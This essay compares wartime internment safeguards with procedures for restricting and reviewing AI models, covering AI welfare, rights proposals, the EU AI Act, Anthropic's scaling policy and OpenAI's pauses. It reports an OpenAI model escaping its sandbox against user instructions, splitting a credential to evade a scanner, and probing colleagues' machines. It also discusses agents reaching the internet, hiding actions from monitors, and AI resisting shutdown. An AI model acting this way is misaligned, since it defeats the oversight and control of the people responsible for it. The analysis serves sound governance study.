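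Class rules also work without a reliable test of each system, and they leave little to a developer's judgement. For example, an inspector can check a company's figure for training computation against records of the computers it used. Prisoner-of-war status is workable for the same reason.

Mistakes also have different consequences. An innocent internee loses years of his life, while restricting a safe model costs its developer money and deprives its users of its benefits. This loss could be large, for example if the model would have sped up medical research, but governments routinely delay new medicines for the sake of safety. Some mistakes in the other direction are permanent. An army that frees a saboteur by mistake can try to arrest him again, but a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot get them back, because anyone may have copied them.

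These arguments work best for early restrictions that impose little burden, and for decisions that nobody can reverse. They are weaker for a long ban on a model that has been in monitored use for a year without serious incident, because by then there is evidence about the model itself. A sensible regulator could use a class rule to decide which systems to examine, and hold those systems back until they have been examined. It could then base longer restrictions on the findings and reconsider them as evidence accumulated. Britain took the first two steps in 1939, although it left most people free while they waited for their hearings. Where the tests are as weak as in the 20% case, the examination adds little, and the regulator would have to rely on the class rule more, and for longer.

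### If AI systems have interests of their own

So far, a mistaken restriction harms only developers and users. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that this may change by around 2035. They see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally for their own sake, either because they are conscious or because they are agents in a sufficiently strong sense. Each reason depends on an ethical claim, such as that consciousness is enough to matter morally, and a claim about computing, such as that certain ways of processing information are enough for consciousness. Long and colleagues warn against both mistreating systems that matter and making sacrifices for systems that do not. Because either error could do grave harm, they doubt that erring on the side of caution settles the question.

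Experts are far from agreement. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people who work on these or related subjects. The respondents' median estimate was a 20% chance that computer systems with subjective experience will exist by 2030, and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably contained too many people who take the idea seriously.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims consider what this would mean for safety work in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). Confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown would look like harms if AI systems had interests, and they are also standard tools for overseeing AI, as *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. *AI Welfare Risks*, which summarises a philosophy paper, reaches a similar conclusion about restricting what AI systems may do and about reinforcement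 learning (training by reward). MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, regards this tension as the sharpest idea in the field. Participants in the expert survey showed little agreement on whether safety and welfare work would conflict, and some pointed out that a model with good goals would need less coercive control.

If AI systems have interests, restricting harmless ones as a class wrongs them, which strengthens the argument for individual assessment. But assessing an AI system individually consists largely of watching it and often of deceiving it about its situation. The Fourth Convention forbids an army to coerce civilians under its protection into giving information. A comparable rule for AI could rule out some of the tests that show whether a system is dangerous. A class restriction based on training computation requires no surveillance. A regulator that cared about AI welfare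 would therefore have to weigh harmful tests against unnecessary restrictions.

It would also have to decide whether to count the interests of the model or of each run. If the model's interests count, pausing a few runs may harm it very little. If each run's interests count, withdrawing a model from service affects an enormous number of individuals at once, nearly all of which have done nothing wrong.

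#### The view that no such duty exists

Others think that none of this should influence policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The AI Welfare Question* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has called work on AI welfare "premature" and "dangerous" because he thinks it could feed public delusions and distort moral priorities. Alexander and Simon cite computer scientist Joanna Bryson's argument that treating robots as persons dehumanises people. Caviola and Saad note the worry that moral concern for AI lets the people responsible for harmful systems escape blame. MINT Lab's review reports that some US states have already moved to ban legal personhood for AI.

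If there is no duty to AI systems, the main moral reason for the internment safeguards disappears, since nobody is losing their liberty. The remaining concerns are accuracy and fairness to developers and users, who could reasonably accept a rough class rule if it were cheap and its purpose were clear. This view is strongest for today's systems, which Alexander and Simon also judge not to qualify as persons. It is harder to apply to future systems, because a government that had adopted it might be slow to notice evidence that the systems had changed.

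There is also a safety argument on this side. Developers often use one model to monitor another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* raises the possibility that a model that cared about the welfare of other models would shield them from correction or shutdown. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in current models.

#### Rights as a safety measure

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems some rights to protect people, whether or not the systems can suffer. They consider future systems at least as capable as humans, which today's law would treat as their makers' property. Such a system would expect its owner to switch it off or change its goals, so it would have reason to resist, and the owner would have reason to act first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by striking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Threats of punishment would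 do little to deter the system, because it already expects to be switched off.

They argue that a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would not solve the problem, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI systems became more powerful, and because it would benefit one side only at the other's expense. They propose instead rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Trade benefits both sides, and if it continues for long enough, peace is worth more to each than victory.

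Whether peace is better than attacking depends on how long trade is likely to last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that victory is worth 10 units once and peaceful trade one unit a year. If there is a 5% chance each year that trade will end, it is worth 20 units on average, so peace is better. If the chance is 20%, trade is worth only five, and attacking is better. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore weakest if people soon have little left to offer. They answer that people may keep a comparative advantage in some work even when AI systems are better at everything, and they concede that these rights would not remove every risk of conflict. A critic could add that a system with bad goals and its own property would have more means to pursue them.

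The proposed rights are similar to the civil capacity that internees keep, so a restricted system could have them too, at least while it expects to run again. A system that expects to be deleted has no reason to care about its contracts.

Alexander and Simon take a different view of the right to continue existing. They suggest that when survival is at stake in a conflict, cooperation may be reliable only if AI systems have the fundamental rights of a natural person. They also argue that a right to continue existing would still allow a compulsory off-switch. Switching a system off with its weights and state saved does not destroy it but takes away its liberty for a time, which the law often allows after a fair procedure. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Unlike the electrician, a paused system does not experience its detention or age during it. A mistaken pause is therefore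 less serious than a mistaken internment, although a system with unfinished projects could lose something if circumstances changed while it was off.

Any such right would change an AI system's behaviour only if the system believed the promise. Salib and Goldstein are more persuasive on this point as long as the company that wants to delete the system also decides whether to honour the right. An independent body with power to overrule the company would make the promise easier to believe, but a body that depended on the same government would help less.

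Alexander and Simon's proposal also leaves out the systems that most need restricting. They would expect an AI person to have sound moral inclinations and to be able to keep promises, so a system that nobody could align with human values would probably not qualify and could be switched off or deleted without a hearing. The Fourth Convention, by contrast, protects saboteurs as well as harmless civilians, partly because an army often cannot tell which it is holding.

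## Reviewing and lifting restrictions on AI systems

A company that holds back a model, or a regulator that moves one into a stricter class, must at some point decide whether to keep the restriction. Five safeguards apply to the same decision about an internee: the army gives its reasons, someone other than the officer who ordered the internment reviews it, reviews take place at fixed intervals, the reviewers can release him, and outsiders may inspect the camp. Four existing arrangements for AI include some of these safeguards, but none includes all five.

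### Reassessment under the EU AI Act

Only the AI Act's arrangement is a legal rule. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider (the company responsible for a model) may ask the Commission to reassess a model that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk. The provider must wait at least six months after the designation and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again, according to The Art of Service, a compliance publisher.

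The six months in Article 52 of the AI Act limit how soon a provider may request reassessment, whereas the similar interval in Article 43 of the Fourth Convention limits how long a government may go without reviewing a case. A designation can therefore last for years without review if the provider never makes a request. If the provider does make one, the Commission must take it into account but may decide not to reassess the model.

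The requirement for new reasons also leaves a gap for decisions that were wrong from the start. If the Commission misread a test result and designated a model because of it, the provider would have no new reason to offer and would probably have to challenge the decision in the EU's courts. An internee accused by a malicious informer is in a similar position if reviewers ask only what is new. Read literally, the paragraph also covers only models that the Commission itself designated. A developer whose model enters the class by exceeding the computation threshold can argue for an exception when it notifies the Commission, but has no express right to a later reassessment.

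These weaknesses matter less than they would in an internment camp, because the model stays on sale. The Commission also earns nothing from the model, so it has no commercial interest in lifting a restriction, unlike those who decide in the other three arrangements.

### Anthropic's reporting cycle

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under version 3.4, in force from July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its publicly deployed models and its riskiest internal ones. The company must explain why the benefits justify the risks, and whether earlier decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. It also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed.

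This is the closest of the four to periodic review, but an internment board decides whether a restriction should continue, while a company uses a Risk Report to explain whether it should continue to develop and sell its models. The models stay on sale even if the report is late.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on risks that competitors would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must also approve. About once a year an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one.

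External review of the conclusions is compulsory only when the Trust requests it or when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In the second case, the outside check on Anthropic therefore depends on the company's own finding.

That finding is now in dispute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the August report with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has probably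 been crossed. Anthropic had revised the definition in April and again in July, explaining that it had proven difficult to put into practice. That is believable, since the pace of research is hard to measure, but an internment board cannot rewrite Article 78 before applying it.

The review also came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. The models were in use throughout that time, whereas an internee whose review is delayed like this spends longer in the camp.

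Anthropic has also lengthened the interval between its checks, which its 2023 policy set at three months. Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished three days late, and that it extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one led to rushed tests. The overstay formula gives this some support, since improving reviews helps more than holding them more often. Still, lengthening a deadline after missing it invites suspicion, even when the reason is sound.

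### OpenAI's two restorations

OpenAI has twice paused its systems and then restored them without a fixed timetable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it kept looking for ways round obstacles that had stopped earlier models. In one experiment, its users told it to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted on GitHub. In another task, it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

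OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access under monitoring, and several weeks later reported no serious evasion.

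These are good grounds for lifting a restriction, because they address OpenAI's reasons for imposing it. But OpenAI also graded the remaining failures, which is a weakness. In one "low-severity" case, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' machines. An independent reviewer might have agreed with the grading, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention one.

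The pause of September 2026 ended in much the same way. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and the agents found flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of this on 23 October. A day earlier, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

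### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment, and on 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was receiving employee-level access. OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the August report's chapter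 on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

METR can publish its findings, which ICRC delegates normally do not do. But Article 143 obliges a state to admit the delegates, while Anthropic chose METR and can choose someone else. METR also has no power to stop a release. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company.

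Redactions can weaken even deep access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others a road map for going faster. The first reason is commercial and the second is a real safety concern, but readers cannot tell which one accounts for a given redaction.

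| | EU Article 52 | Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI's restorations | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Provider must supply new ones | Published, with redactions | Published afterwards | Published, with redactions |
| Separate reviewer | No, the Commission reviews its own decision | Only in some cases | None reported | Yes, but Anthropic chooses |
| Fixed interval | No, only a minimum wait | Three to six months | No | No, access is continuous |
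| Power to lift | Commission | Chief executive and scaling officer | OpenAI | None |
| Outside inspection | The Commission is itself an outsider | Only in some cases | Pilot review, repairs unverified | Yes |

### Who can ask, and who speaks for the system

In the EU, only the provider can ask for reassessment. Anthropic and OpenAI start the process themselves, although Anthropic's Trust can request an external review and Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy. Customers who lose access to a model and people it might harm have no right to a review, and no arrangement gives the system itself a role.

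The closest proposals to let AI systems be heard concern courts in general. Salib and Goldstein propose a right to sue, which would let a system bring its own claims. Alexander and Simon want a fair procedure before anyone switches off a system that counts as a person. Anthropic took a small practical step in November 2025, when it committed to interviewing its models before retiring them and recording any preferences they expressed, without promising to act on them.

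A representative would have trouble taking instructions from an AI model. A model's statements about itself depend on its training, and a dangerous model would have as much reason as a harmless one to ask for release. The representative could still argue from the logs. In the GitHub case, for example, the representative could point out that the model had received conflicting instructions, though that would not excuse its escape from the sandbox.

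Developers will usually argue for lifting restrictions on a model even if it has no lawyer, because they want it back in use. Their interests differ from the model's mainly when they would rather delete it. For now, nobody speaks for the people a mistaken release would harm. Someone assigned to argue against lifting each restriction would help them more than a lawyer for the model would.

### Commercial pressure on reviews

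Reviews could become regular opportunities to remove safeguards, because a developer makes money when a restriction ends. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, possibly in the largest such offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The history of Anthropic's policy gives this worry some weight. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals in its published roadmap are not hard commitments either. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety,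 but only while it believes the lead is significant. A rival's progress could therefore end the delay even if the model were no safer. Under the 2025 Commentary, by contrast, the army's duty to release the electrician does not depend on what the enemy does.

The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly by arguing that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. Anthropic adds that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Both points may be right, but they are reasons to change a rule, and a company should argue for that change separately from any decision about a particular model. Otherwise the company can respond to a model's failing the test by changing the test. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments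 are adequate, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, advocate rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies.

Abolishing reviews would not remove the pressure to lift restrictions. A company can lift a voluntary safeguard at any time, and a scheduled review at least produces reasons that outsiders can challenge.

### Graded release

Releasing a dangerous system may also do far more harm than restricting a safe one. In an invented example, keeping a safe model restricted for six months does one unit of harm, and fully releasing a dangerous one does 200. Full release then does less expected harm than restriction only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below one in 201, or about 0.5%. The earlier test that caught 80% of dangerous models left 20 of them among the 875 that passed, a risk of 2.3%. A regulator that could only choose between full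 release and none would therefore keep all 875 restricted, although 855 of them are safe.

Suppose the regulator can first allow a limited, monitored release to vetted customers. This brings half the benefit, and a dangerous model does only ten units of harm before someone stops it. The expected harm is about 0.23 units per model and the expected benefit about 0.49, so limited release is worthwhile immediately. The table assumes that monitoring exposes three-quarters of the remaining dangerous models every six months.

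| Time in limited release | Dangerous models remaining | Risk | Expected harm of full release | Expected benefit of full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 875 | 2.3% | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| Six months | 5 of 860 | 0.6% | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| One year | About 1 of 856 | 0.15% | 0.3 | About 1 |

After a year, full release is worthwhile too. This result depends mostly on monitoring exposing three-quarters of dangerous models. If those models behave well whenever someone is watching, as they might during a test, monitoring exposes none of them and the risk stays at 2.3%. Graded release must also be reversible at every stage, which rules out publishing the weights until the very end, if at all.

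OpenAI followed this approach in July, when it restored only limited internal use. The file board in Iraq did something similar when it approved some detainees for release to guarantors.

### Reviews that events trigger

Fixed intervals alone are a poor way to schedule reviews when AI systems change quickly. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. If so, a six-month gap between reviews now covers about as much progress as a year did then.

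Anthropic's 30-day rule for riskier internal models helps, but the company decides whether the rule applies. Outsiders could more easily check review triggers such as a reported breach, a new tool, or a newly found flaw in the software used to contain a model. OpenAI found such a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, while testing its defences. Such a discovery makes a model more dangerous to run even though the model has not changed.

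Events can also favour lifting a restriction, as when a developer repairs the fault that led to it. Article 132 requires release as soon as the reason for internment ends, but a similar rule would be risky for AI while the developer judges its own repairs. An event that points to danger could justify an immediate pause, which the developer can reverse later, but a repair would only start a review. The restriction would stay in force until the reviewers had finished, unlike a West Bank detention order, which lapses unless someone renews it. A slow reviewer would then keep a safe model restricted for longer than necessary, so the reviewer would also need a deadline, perhaps the 30 days that Anthropic allows its external reviewers for comments.
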